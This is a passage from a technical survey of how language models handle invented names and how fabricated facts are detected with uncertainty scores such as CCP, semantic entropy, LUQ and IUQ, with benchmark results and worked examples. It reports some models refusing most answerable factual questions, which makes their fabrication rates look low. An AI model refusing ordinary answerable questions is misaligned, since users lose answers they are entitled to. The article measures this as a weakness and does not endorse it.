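The two reasoning models rarely said that an invented thing existed, but they usually described it when asked to. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B. When asked what invented terms meant, it described them in 55% of its answers at low effort and 41% at medium. However, Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers, and at medium effort the model failed to finish about a fifth of its answers to these questions. The questions it finished may have been easier to reject.

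Larger models don't consistently fabricate less. Within the Qwen 3 family, the rate of explaining invented names fell from 31% with 1.7 billion parameters to 10% with 14 billion, then rose to 23.5% with 32 billion. Jung and Gonen found a similar rise in Llama on questions about the meaning of terms, from 26% with Llama 3.1 8B to 51% with Llama 3.3 70B. But these models differ in version as well as size. Bang and colleagues tested both versions at 70B and found that 3.1 accepted 41% of mixed names and 3.3 accepted 67%, so much of the rise in Llama may come from changes in training.

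Llama 3 8B fabricated least often and ChatGLM3 6B most often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that smaller models fabricate more, but they tested only four models, all fairly small and from different developers, so they can't separate the effects of size and training.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) concludes that model family matters more than size. It tested 35 open models with questions about things missing from documents they had been given. At the shortest document length, and with the best settings for each model, Llama 3.1 fabricated answers to 40% of these questions at 8B, 50% at 70B and 27% at 405B. GLM 4.5, from another family, did so for 1.2%. Checking a document is a different task from recognising an unfamiliar name, but in both tasks fabrication shows no steady trend with model size.

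PhantomBench's rates are for models answering from memory, and Jung and Gonen didn't measure how much web search would lower them. They expect search to help less with rare real terms, which return a few results that a model may still misinterpret. They also warn that in languages other than English, a search may find too little about real things and make models decline too often. For a misspelling such as "Albert Einstan", search would probably return pages about Einstein, leading the model to correct the name instead of refusing to answer.

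No developer seems to have published comparable rates for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish on their tests of new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for its model Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, the model did better on nearly every measure of honesty than any other Claude model tested. But a false premise can be any mistaken assumption, so even this test doesn't directly measure how a model handles invented names.

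Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no separate section on false premises or invented names. It reports that, when answering from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A model that declines less often may also be more likely to describe an invented person, but the card doesn't test this.

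Models that recall more facts aren't necessarily better at declining questions they can't answer correctly. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge, but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined.

### Low rates that come from refusing everything

Some of the models with the lowest fabrication rates also refuse many questions about real things. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B declined to describe about 80% of the mixed names, but it also refused 83% of short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined only 34% of the mixed names and refused just 4% of the answerable questions. On these figures, GPT-4o was more prone to fabrication, but it was the only one of the two that declined invented names more often than answerable questions.

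The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama, because many of the short questions ask for obscure details that it may not have learned. When Bang and colleagues asked for longer answers on better-known subjects, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 23% of the time. The control questions should therefore take the same form as the trap questions.

KGHaluBench's questions about real people resemble the biography requests in MulFactTrap. In a typical question, the model has to give a 200-word overview of Robin Williams, including his occupation, place of birth and children. Robertson and colleagues put such questions about randomly chosen people and things to 25 models. GPT-OSS 20B declined to answer 56% of them, GPT-5 mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%.

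Refusing to answer can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B matched the right person or thing equally often, in 38.8% of cases. Llama declined to answer in 31.2% of cases and was wrong in the remaining 30%, while Gemma declined in only 2.5% and was wrong in 58.7%. Llama seems far better by hallucination rate alone, though it recognised no more of the subjects.

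Some of these refusals are sensible, since a random Wikidata entry may be very obscure. Comparing a model with one that knows more helps show whether it declines too often. GPT-5 declined only 10% of the questions, while GPT-5 mini declined 50%. Yet Robertson and colleagues found that about 8% of each model's answers were about the wrong subject. So many of the questions that GPT-5 mini declined were answerable, though perhaps not by GPT-5 mini.

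A model that often declines questions about real subjects may still answer questions about invented ones. GPT-OSS 20B declined more KGHaluBench questions than any other model, yet at low reasoning effort it explained more than half of PhantomBench's invented terms. The difference may come from the wording, the subject matter or the reasoning setting.

A model can fabricate little without refusing often. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a test in which half the questions were about facts in a set of documents and half were about facts missing from them. GLM-4.5 correctly answered 96.7% of the questions about facts in the documents and fabricated answers to only 2.1% of the others. Llama 3.1 70B did worse on both, at 86.3% and 38.8%. The models were given the documents, which makes it easier to identify missing facts than when answering from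 memory.

### Five answers that tend to agree

Zhang and colleagues also looked at how often each model fabricated across its five answers to the same question. For a given invented name, a model tended to fabricate either in all five answers or in none.

Some of this pattern may come from the method. If the five answers came from a single beam search, they would resemble each other. The names could also contribute. A model that treats "Albert Einstan" as Einstein will probably do so in every answer, while one that accepts a recombined name may invent a life for that person each time.

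Five answers to one question provide much less information than answers to five different questions. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent answers as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per question and *ρ* is the correlation between labels for the same question. With 385 answers, five per question and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, the sample is equivalent to about 92 independent answers. With a correlation of 1, the equivalent is 77, the number of names. Adding names is therefore a better way to measure how often a model fabricates than collecting more answers about the same names.

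Answers with the same label can differ in content. A model could invent a birthplace for the made-up person in each of five answers, either giving a different one each time or repeating the same one. Both cases get five fabrication labels, but a score based on disagreement can detect only the first.

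## Scoring each fact from token probabilities

To score a biography fact by fact, a prompted model first splits it into atomic facts. For each fact, the model then picks out the words in the biography that express it, so that software can look up their token probabilities. A formula turns those probabilities into a score for the fact.

### Splitting the answer and finding the tokens

Zhang and colleagues used Yi-Lightning for the first two steps. Their splitting prompt contains two worked examples. One is an ordinary sentence about a man born in London. The other is the description of "Albert Einstan" as a German-born physicist, which splits into facts such as these:

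- Albert Einstan was German-born.
- Many people regard him as a scientist.
- Many people regard him as one of the most influential scientists.
- Many people regard him as one of the most influential scientists of the 20th century.

The Einstan example shows the splitter that it must not change false facts. Without that instruction, a model might write "Albert Einstein was German-born" or leave out a claim that looks false. A fact-checker would mark the corrected fact as supported, even though the tested model wrote about Einstan. "Einstein" would also have no token probability, because the word doesn't appear in the answer. A fact that the splitter leaves out gets no score.

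Fadeeva and colleagues find the tokens for each fact by showing a model the fact and the sentence it came from, then asking which words in the sentence help to derive the fact. Zhang and colleagues do the same with the whole answer instead of one sentence. Software then converts the words into token positions using the tested model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One token can belong to several facts.

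### Four scores for one sentence

Suppose an answer has *m* tokens, and *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gave to the token at position *j*, given the question and all the earlier tokens. Our example is the sentence "He practised law in Dover" from an invented biography of Donald Robinette Biden Jr. For simplicity, each word is one token, and the table lists every word that could have appeared. The figures are illustrative.

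| Word written | Its probability | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| He | 0.9 | She 0.1 |
| practised | 0.5 | studied 0.5 |
| law | 0.8 | medicine 0.2 |
| in | 0.9 | near 0.1 |
| Dover | 0.4 | Wilmington 0.4, Newark 0.2 |

The sequence probability is the product *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ. Here it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.13. A high probability means low uncertainty, so the uncertainty score is 1 − *P*, or 0.87. Agnimo and colleagues instead use the negative natural logarithm, −ln *P*, which is 2.04 here and ranks answers in the same order.

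The product shrinks with every token, so a long answer looks uncertain even if every token had a high probability. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of only 0.006. The length-normalised form replaces *P* with its *m*th root, which is the geometric average of the token probabilities. For the earlier example, the average is 0.66 and the score is 0.34. Many studies report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the same average (1.50 in that example) and again gives the same ranking.

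Token entropy, *H*ⱼ = −Σ *p*ⱼ(*v*) ln *p*ⱼ(*v*), measures how widely the model spread its probability at position *j*. The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *p*ⱼ(*v*) is the probability of *v* at that position. At "Dover" the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.05, and the average over the five words is 0.58. Entropy also depends on the words the model didn't write. If 60 other towns had shared the remaining 0.6 equally, "Dover" would still have a probability of 0.4, but the entropy would be 3.13.

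Zhang and colleagues print a different formula for "predictive entropy", one of the scores they compare with RU. It sums *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ over only the written tokens and omits the minus sign. Even with the sign restored, a written token with probability 0.4 would add 0.37 and one with probability 0.01 only 0.05, so the less likely token would count as less uncertain. If their software uses the printed formula, their results for this score are a poor guide to how true entropy would perform.

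Fact-level maximum probability applies the product to one fact at a time. If *C* is the set of token positions that belong to a fact, the score is MP(*C*) = 1 − the product of *p*ⱼ over all *j* in *C*. The name comes from the assumption that the software always writes the most probable token, which isn't true of randomly sampled answers. The example sentence contains two facts:

- "He practised law" has the product 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its score is 0.64.
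- "He practised in Dover" has the product 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.16, so its score is 0.84.

### Counting only the uncertainty that bears on truth

Both scores are high partly because "studied" was as likely as "practised". But a man can study law and then practise it, so the model's uncertainty between the two words doesn't suggest that either statement is false. Fadeeva and colleagues designed Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) to remove this kind of uncertainty.

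The next table shows the three kinds of uncertainty at a single token, "lawyer", which the model writes after "He became a".

| Possible next word | Probability | Relation to "He became a lawyer" | What the model is uncertain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 0.45 | Same statement | |
| solicitor | 0.15 | Entails it | Which wording to use |
| dentist | 0.20 | Contradicts it | Which value to give |
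| father | 0.20 | Neutral | Which fact to state |

Replacing the model's word with "solicitor" would leave the biography's claim much the same. "Father" would make it a claim about something else, and both claims could be true. Of the three alternatives, only "dentist" conflicts with the original claim about what he did for a living. A model that splits its probability between conflicting answers probably lacks the information to pick the right one.

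CCP is therefore the probability of the meaning the model expressed, given that it stated a fact of that type. This equals P(meaning and type) / P(type), by the definition of conditional probability. Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one type of fact, so the fraction simplifies to P(meaning) / P(type).

An NLI model supplies both quantities. The software replaces the written word with each alternative and compares the new text with the original. If the new text entails the original, the alternative has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative has a different meaning but belongs to the same type of fact. If it is neutral, the alternative belongs to another type and drops out. This gives

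CCP(word) = *E* / (*E* + *D*),

where *E* is the total probability of the entailing words, including the written word itself, and *D* is the total probability of the contradicting words. For "lawyer", *E* is 0.6, *D* is 0.2 and the neutral 0.2 is left out, so CCP is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The plain token probability was only 0.45.

The score for a whole fact is 1 minus the product of the CCP values of its words. Function words such as "he" and "in" count as 1. In the earlier example, "studied" is neutral, so "practised" also gets 1. "Law" gets 0.8 and "Dover" gets 0.4, if the NLI model treats medicine and the other towns as contradictions. The score for practising law falls from 0.64 to 0.20, and the score for practising in Dover from 0.84 to 0.60. The gap between them widens from 0.20 to 0.40, so the town now stands out as the doubtful detail.

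That result depends on the NLI model's labels, which are debatable. A man can practise law in two towns, so Wilmington doesn't strictly contradict Dover. If the NLI model labels Wilmington as neutral, CCP for "Dover" rises from 0.40 to 0.67, and the fact looks more certain than it should. The labels also depend on how much text the NLI model is given. Fadeeva and colleagues got the best results by giving it only the earlier words of the same fact. When they gave it the whole sentence up to the word in question, it labelled too many alternatives as entailing the original, and CCP's ROC-AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.59.

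CCP also can't detect a false value when the model assigns it a high probability. If "Dover" had a probability of 0.99, the fact would get an uncertainty score near zero whether or not the man existed.

### The original biography experiment

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP in 2024 on biographies of real people, most of them famous. For the English part, they asked GPT-4 to list the most famous people since 1900 and had four models each write 100 biographies of up to 256 tokens. GPT-4 split the biographies into about 12,700 facts. FActScore, the automatic fact-checker by Min and colleagues, found support in Wikipedia for 71% to 89% of the facts, depending on the model.

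The table gives the ROC-AUC for telling unsupported facts from supported ones. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own claim is true.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Maximum probability | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
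| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP came first for every model, but even its best result is far from reliable. Its result for GPT-3.5 Turbo may be weak because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives for each token, compared with ten for the other models. For Vicuna, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered CCP's result by 0.02.

All the scores did worse when Fadeeva and colleagues included more of each biography. The researchers suggest this happened because models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones.

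In the other three languages, people checked the facts by hand. CCP reached 0.64 for Yi 6B in Chinese, 0.68 for Vikhr 7B in Russian and 0.66 for Jais 13B in Arabic. It outperformed the other scores each time, though P(True) was within 0.01 of it in Chinese. For GPT-4 in Arabic, CCP reached only 0.56, but GPT-4 made few errors there, so that figure is based on about 15 false facts.

Two people also checked 100 English facts from Vicuna's biographies. Against their labels, CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 and FActScore 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can compete with a fact-checker that uses Wikipedia. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 30 of the 100 facts were false, and with so few, CCP's score could easily be off by 0.1. The comparison also favours CCP because it can rank facts more finely than FActScore, which gives only a yes-or-no verdict.

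On the same 100 facts, FActScore agreed with the human labels 77% of the time, and CCP's ROC-AUC was 0.74 against FActScore's labels but 0.78 against the human ones. Some of the low figures in the table may therefore reflect FActScore's mistakes.

### How CCP has fared since

Later studies mostly confirm that CCP is the best of the probability-based scores that need no training. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, tested it on Mistral 7B's answers about eight subjects, including cities, films and inventions. They measured PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which for random scores equals the share of false facts. CCP was best or tied for best among the untrained scores on all eight subjects. On biographies it reached 0.50, compared with 0.42 for average token entropy and 0.29 for random scores. But a small detector they trained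 on labelled biographies reached 0.66. Four of the researchers, including Fadeeva, had also worked on the original CCP study, so this isn't a fully independent check.

A separate group found a smaller advantage for CCP. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) compared five scores on 20,751 facts from short answers in English, French, Spanish and German. CCP had the highest ROC-AUC, at 0.772, but token entropy reached 0.737 and the plain probability of the written tokens 0.732. They kept only answers on which two judge models agreed about every fact, which removed many ambiguous cases and may have made the task easier.

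Even so, CCP would disappoint most users. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true facts, it caught 48% of the false ones. With a stricter threshold, at which 80% of its warnings were right, it caught only 23.5%.

Estimates of the time CCP adds differ greatly. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it added 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller NLI model that worked equally well. Dentan and colleagues measured 124%, so computing the score took longer than writing the answers. None of these figures includes the time a prompted model needs to split the answer. The tests used different hardware and answers of very different lengths, so anyone planning to use CCP would have to time it on their own system.

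Agnimo and colleagues tested a version of CCP that, unlike the original, uses an NLI model to compare single tokens without the words around them and takes the product over the whole answer instead of one fact. The average ROC-AUC over three models was 0.72 for short factual questions and 0.62 for long answers. The length of the product may partly explain the lower result for long answers. If each of 235 tokens has a CCP of 0.98, the product is below 0.01, and almost every long answer gets a score near the maximum. These results are therefore weak evidence about CCP as a score for single facts.

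Simple probability scores remain competitive with trained detectors on newer models. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared untrained scores with small detectors trained on other kinds of questions, using answers from Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B about 500 people, places, works and events. For Gemma and Llama, the untrained scores were often as good or better. Performance was modest overall, and some trained detectors were close to chance on some subjects. The study didn't test CCP.

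### From fact scores to one score for the answer

Some comparisons need a single number for each answer. Zhang and colleagues compute two from the fact scores, the mean and the maximum.

Scoring an answer by the mean of its fact scores can rank two answers differently than scoring it by the maximum. Suppose one biography has four facts with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has four facts that each score 0.5. The second biography is more uncertain by the mean (0.5 against 0.3) but less uncertain by the maximum (0.5 against 0.9).

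The maximum suits a user who wants a warning about any false statement, because one doubtful fact is enough to raise it. But it also rises with the number of facts. If each fact has an independent 10% chance of scoring above 0.9, the chance of at least one such score is 41% for an answer with five facts and 88% for one with 20. A single splitting or mapping error can also determine the result.

The mean is steadier and better suited to answers that are doubtful throughout, as a wholly invented biography may be, but a few false details can have little effect on it when there are many safe ones. It also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' condition that an answer with more facts should get a higher score, because adding a fact with a below-average score lowers the mean. In their tests on invented names, neither choice was consistently better.

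Within each fact, CCP multiplies the values of the words. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried the geometric average, the ordinary average and the lowest value. ROC-AUC was 0.66 for the product and 0.64 to 0.65 for the others, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so the choice made little difference. Dentan and colleagues also got their best results with the product.

### Where fact scoring goes wrong

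The first step can introduce errors because a splitter may divide the same answer differently each time. Three of the four Einstan facts listed above repeat the claim that he was a scientist and add detail to it. If the model was confident about that claim, the repetition lowers the mean. If the splitter produced only the longest version, the same answer would get a different score.

Dentan and colleagues avoid prompted splitters because their results vary and they take at least as much computing as writing the answer. Their software starts a new piece at each function word or punctuation mark, which would divide the earlier example into "He practised law" and "in Dover". This takes 0.2% of the time needed to write the answers and always gives the same result. But a piece such as "in Dover" is not a claim on its own, so the NLI model's input has to include the surrounding words.

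The mapping step can fail even after a good split. Fadeeva and colleagues left out about 5% of Vicuna's facts because they couldn't match them to the original text, sometimes because the model had listed words that weren't there. In a test with invented names, the missing facts might well include those that the splitter had corrected, so leaving them out could bias the result. The software may also look up the wrong occurrence of a repeated word, such as "Dover" appearing first as a birthplace and later as a workplace. This is more likely when the mapping prompt covers the whole answer, as it did in MulFactTrap.

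Facts in an answer also depend on one another. Each token's probability depends on the earlier text, so once the model invents one fact, it is more likely to invent others that fit it. After "He practised law in Dover", the model may give "Delaware" a probability near 1 when it names the bar he belonged to. His bar membership then gets a low uncertainty score, although it depends entirely on the doubtful fact before it. Shelmanov and colleagues list this dependence among the main difficulties in scoring generated text. Facts can also share words. In the display that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, a word that belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable fact isn't highlighted, so users may not see part of a warning.

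The last difficulty is that many commercial models return few or no token probabilities. With an open model, a tester who saved only the text can recover the probabilities by running the model over the finished answer, as Agnimo and colleagues did for one of their data sets. With a closed model, a tester can run the text through an open model and use that model's internal signals instead. Srey and colleagues tried this and consider it promising. Fadeeva and colleagues object to such substitutes because the second model might have written something quite different, so its uncertainty may not match that of the model that wrote the answer.

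Another option is to ask the model how confident it is in each fact. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* includes this among the scores it compares on biographies from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) has DeepSeek Flash write exactly five facts about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each fact. This makes splitting and mapping unnecessary, but the result is no longer an ordinary biography. A judge model marked 20 of the 100 facts as contradicted by Wikipedia, but the researchers checked those labels and found that 15 were wrong. That left five facts known to be false, too few to show whether the stated confidences distinguish true facts from false ones.

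## Scoring by disagreement between answers and by the model's internal state

A model with no information about a person's birthplace will often name a different town each time someone asks. Sampling-based scores measure this disagreement. Other methods compute a score from the model's internal state, usually after being trained on labelled examples.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

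1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if an NLI model finds that each entails the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*.

The NLI model sees the question along with each answer, because the single word "Scranton" entails nothing by itself.

Suppose a model answers "Where was Donald Robinette Biden Jr. born?" ten times, with these invented results:

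| Birthplace | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Dover | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Wilmington | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Queens | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to 1.28 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers named Scranton, in whatever words, they would form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy would be 0. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, when no two agree. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is 0.44 for this example.

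The table uses the "discrete" version of the score, which counts the answers in each group. The standard version adds up the probabilities the model gave to those answers, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well, so the discrete version can replace the standard one when a company hides its model's token probabilities.

Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average ROC-AUC of 0.790, using ten samples per question. The test used one-sentence answers to trivia, science and arithmetic questions from six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, about 0.1 lower. P(True), the model's rating of its own answer, reached 0.698.

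The grouping can also treat compatible answers as disagreeing. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers were put in different groups and the model appeared uncertain even though both were correct.

### Why whole biographies break the grouping

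Two biographies entail each other only if they contain the same information. If one includes a birthplace and a law degree, and another includes the same birthplace and two children, neither entails the other, though both may be true. Ten biographies will therefore almost always form ten groups and get the maximum score of 2.30, whether the subject is Albert Einstein or an invented name.

Farquhar and colleagues ask questions about each claim and group the short answers. They prompt a model twice, each time for three questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times in as few words as possible. For each question, they sort the three answers and the original claim into groups and compute the entropy, which they then average over all six questions.

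For the claim "He practised law in Dover", one question might be "Where did he practise law?" If the new answers are Dover, Wilmington and Newark, the claim and the three answers form groups of 2, 1 and 1. Their entropy is 1.04, and the maximum for four texts is 1.39.

Two adjustments matter for invented people. The software groups two answers together if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other, a looser rule than the one for short answers. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the question gets the maximum entropy, so a model that writes a confident biography but can't answer questions about it would get a high uncertainty score.

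Farquhar and colleagues tried this method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. The method had a higher ROC-AUC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but the test was small. The researchers identify writing good questions as the main source of errors.

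### Counting how many other answers support a fact

A simpler approach keeps the sampled biographies whole and checks how far each supports a given statement. LUQ, a method covered in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, does this for each sentence of the original biography. An NLI model compares the sentence with a sampled biography and returns probabilities for entailment (*p*ₑ), contradiction (*p*꜀) and neutrality. LUQ computes *p*ₑ / (*p*ₑ + *p*꜀), which leaves out neutrality, averages it over the samples, and subtracts the average from one to get the uncertainty. There are two variants. LUQ-atomic scores atomic facts instead of sentences, and LUQ-pair compares each sentence with the most similar sentence in each sample, because NLI models handle long texts poorly.

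The table shows LUQ's formula and two alternatives for "He practised law in Dover", using illustrative probabilities and three sampled biographies.

| Sampled biography | *p*ₑ | *p*꜀ | LUQ's formula | Entailment only, *p*ₑ | Non-contradiction, 1 − *p*꜀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also has him practising in Dover | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Has him practising only in Wilmington | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
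| Doesn't mention his work | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average support | | | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The formulas differ most on the biography that doesn't mention his work. LUQ treats it as half support, the non-contradiction score as almost full support, and the entailment score as almost none. Counting an omission against a claim makes some sense because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned well but may never repeat a random invention. It can also penalize true facts, since a short biography has to leave out many of them.

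### Facts invented to fit earlier ones

Biographies can also agree because they share a mistake. Once a model has given someone the wrong profession, it tends to add a matching employer and awards, so samples that begin with the same mistake contain similar details and support each other. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) introduces a score for this problem, called Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification.

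Their example is Rory Byrne, a real engineer and racing-car designer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote five biographies of him, and three of them supported the claim that he was an Irish architect. One also credited him with a firm called "Baxter Byrne Associates", a building called "Arkangel Tower" and two awards. All 11 claims in it were false. But when the researchers asked for his profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

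IUQ combines both kinds of evidence. It first measures support, the share of five sampled biographies that entail a claim. The model then writes up to three questions about the claim, answers each three times without seeing the biography, and estimates what percentage of the biography, up to and including the claim, those answers contradict. One minus the average estimate is the claim's faithfulness, *F*. For "is an Irish architect", support was 0.60 but faithfulness was only 0.17.

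A claim also inherits doubt from the claims before it. Its weight is

*W*(*c*ᵢ) = Σ (1 − *F*(*c*ⱼ)) e^(−*λ*(*i* − *j*)), summed over *j* = 1 to *i*,

where *λ* sets how quickly the influence of an earlier claim fades. Byrne's first two claims have faithfulness scores of 0.17 and 0.40. If the influence halves with each step (an illustrative choice), the first gets a weight of 0.83 and the second 0.60 + 0.42 = 1.02. The final score is meant to rise with this weight and fall with support. The printed formula multiplies the weight by support, which would make well-supported claims look more doubtful, so anyone who wants to use IUQ should check the released code.

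The contradiction estimates are rough. The model rated "He is an architect" as 50% contradictory to the claim that Byrne was an Irish architect, although the two are compatible. Questions about awards had the opposite problem. The answers named other awards, which didn't contradict the invented one, so that claim got a faithfulness score of 0.72. Its low support score of 0.20 was a better sign that the award was invented.

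Fan and colleagues compared IUQ with other scores on six models, using 50 biography subjects and 50 other topics such as the Watts riots. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for detecting false claims.

| Score | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Closeness centrality (graph-based) | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Support alone | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Token entropy of the short answers alone | 0.705 | 0.600 |
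| CCP (without GPT-4o) | 0.651 | 0.533 |

IUQ's advantage is modest but fairly consistent, except for GPT-4o on biographies, where it scored 0.748 and the graph-based score was 0.749. Most of IUQ's performance comes from support, and the questions add about 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on other topics. Passing doubt on to later claims adds little. When the researchers removed this step for four models, the average for biographies fell only from 0.856 to 0.849.

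Fan and colleagues also tested whether models invent facts to fit what they have already written. They changed IUQ to look for contradictions with the claims that come after a given claim, which can't have influenced it. ROC-AUC fell by 0.010 to 0.035 for all six models on biographies, and it fell for five of the six on other topics. They take this as confirmation, but the changed version also stops comparing the answers with the claim itself, which could explain the drop even if earlier claims had no effect. The Byrne example illustrates the mechanism persuasively, and the mechanism is plausible given how models write, but this experiment doesn't isolate it.

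### Which design choices matter

Methods for comparing answers differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell from separate papers which parts help. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tests them side by side on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote an original answer and ten samples for each of 500 biography requests and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The researchers varied the unit they scored (sentences or atomic facts), the text they compared it with, and the formula for agreement.

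The table gives the range across the five models, using the best formula of each type for each model. The last column gives the total number of extra requests to a language model for an answer with 25 facts in five sentences, calculated from the study's formulas. This total includes the requests for splitting answers and writing questions.

| What the score compares | ROC-AUC, biographies | ROC-AUC, science and geography | Extra model requests |
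|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact with whole sampled answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Each fact's place in a graph of facts and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Answers to a question about each fact | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Each sentence with whole sampled answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
| Each sentence with its closest match in each sample | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
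| Answers to questions about each sentence | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 | 65 |

Comparing each fact with whole sampled answers gives the best results for the computation it needs. Among the scores that do this, plain entailment beat both LUQ's formula and non-contradiction for every model on both sets of questions. On GPT-4o mini's biographies, for example, it reached 0.77, against 0.73 for LUQ's formula and 0.69 for non-contradiction. It therefore seems to help to treat a fact's absence from a sampled answer as a sign that the fact may be fabricated.

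The graph-based scores link each fact to every answer that entails it and rate well-connected facts as more reliable. They did better in seven of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.01, and they need nearly three times as many requests. Asking the model to state its confidence in each fact gave 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies, which is worse than checking the fact against samples.

Questions about single facts did badly, although a similar method worked for Farquhar and colleagues. The study explains why using the example claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, and a model that knows them all will appear inconsistent. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which leave fewer right answers,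 and asked six questions about each instead of one. IUQ's results also fit this explanation, since its short answers were weak evidence alone but useful when combined with support.

Increasing the number of samples from one to three raised ROC-AUC by about 0.05 to 0.07 when comparing facts with whole answers, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

In the study, averaging the fact scores was the best way overall to get one score for the whole answer. Using only the least certain fact lowered the correlation with the answer's accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, so a single doubtful fact is a poor guide to the accuracy of a whole biography. For a user who wants to improve the answer, deleting the less certain facts is more useful than scoring the whole. Removing the less certain half of the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct ones from 72% to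 about 90%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into facts and judged each fact, including those from its own answers. This probably didn't distort the comparison much, because GPT-4o agreed with its judgments on about 90% of a sample of facts. A larger limitation for trap questions is that every subject in the study exists, and the science and geography subjects were those with the longest Wikipedia articles. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for poorly documented subjects.

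### Probes that read hidden states

These methods all judge a model by what it writes, but a model may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result, so semantic entropy is low, while the model's hidden state resembles those typical of uncertainty. The example comes from a very small model, with half a billion parameters, and the paper offers it only as an illustration.

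A hidden state is the list of numbers, often thousands of them, that a model holds for a token after each layer of its computation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the text is false. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the standard linear form,

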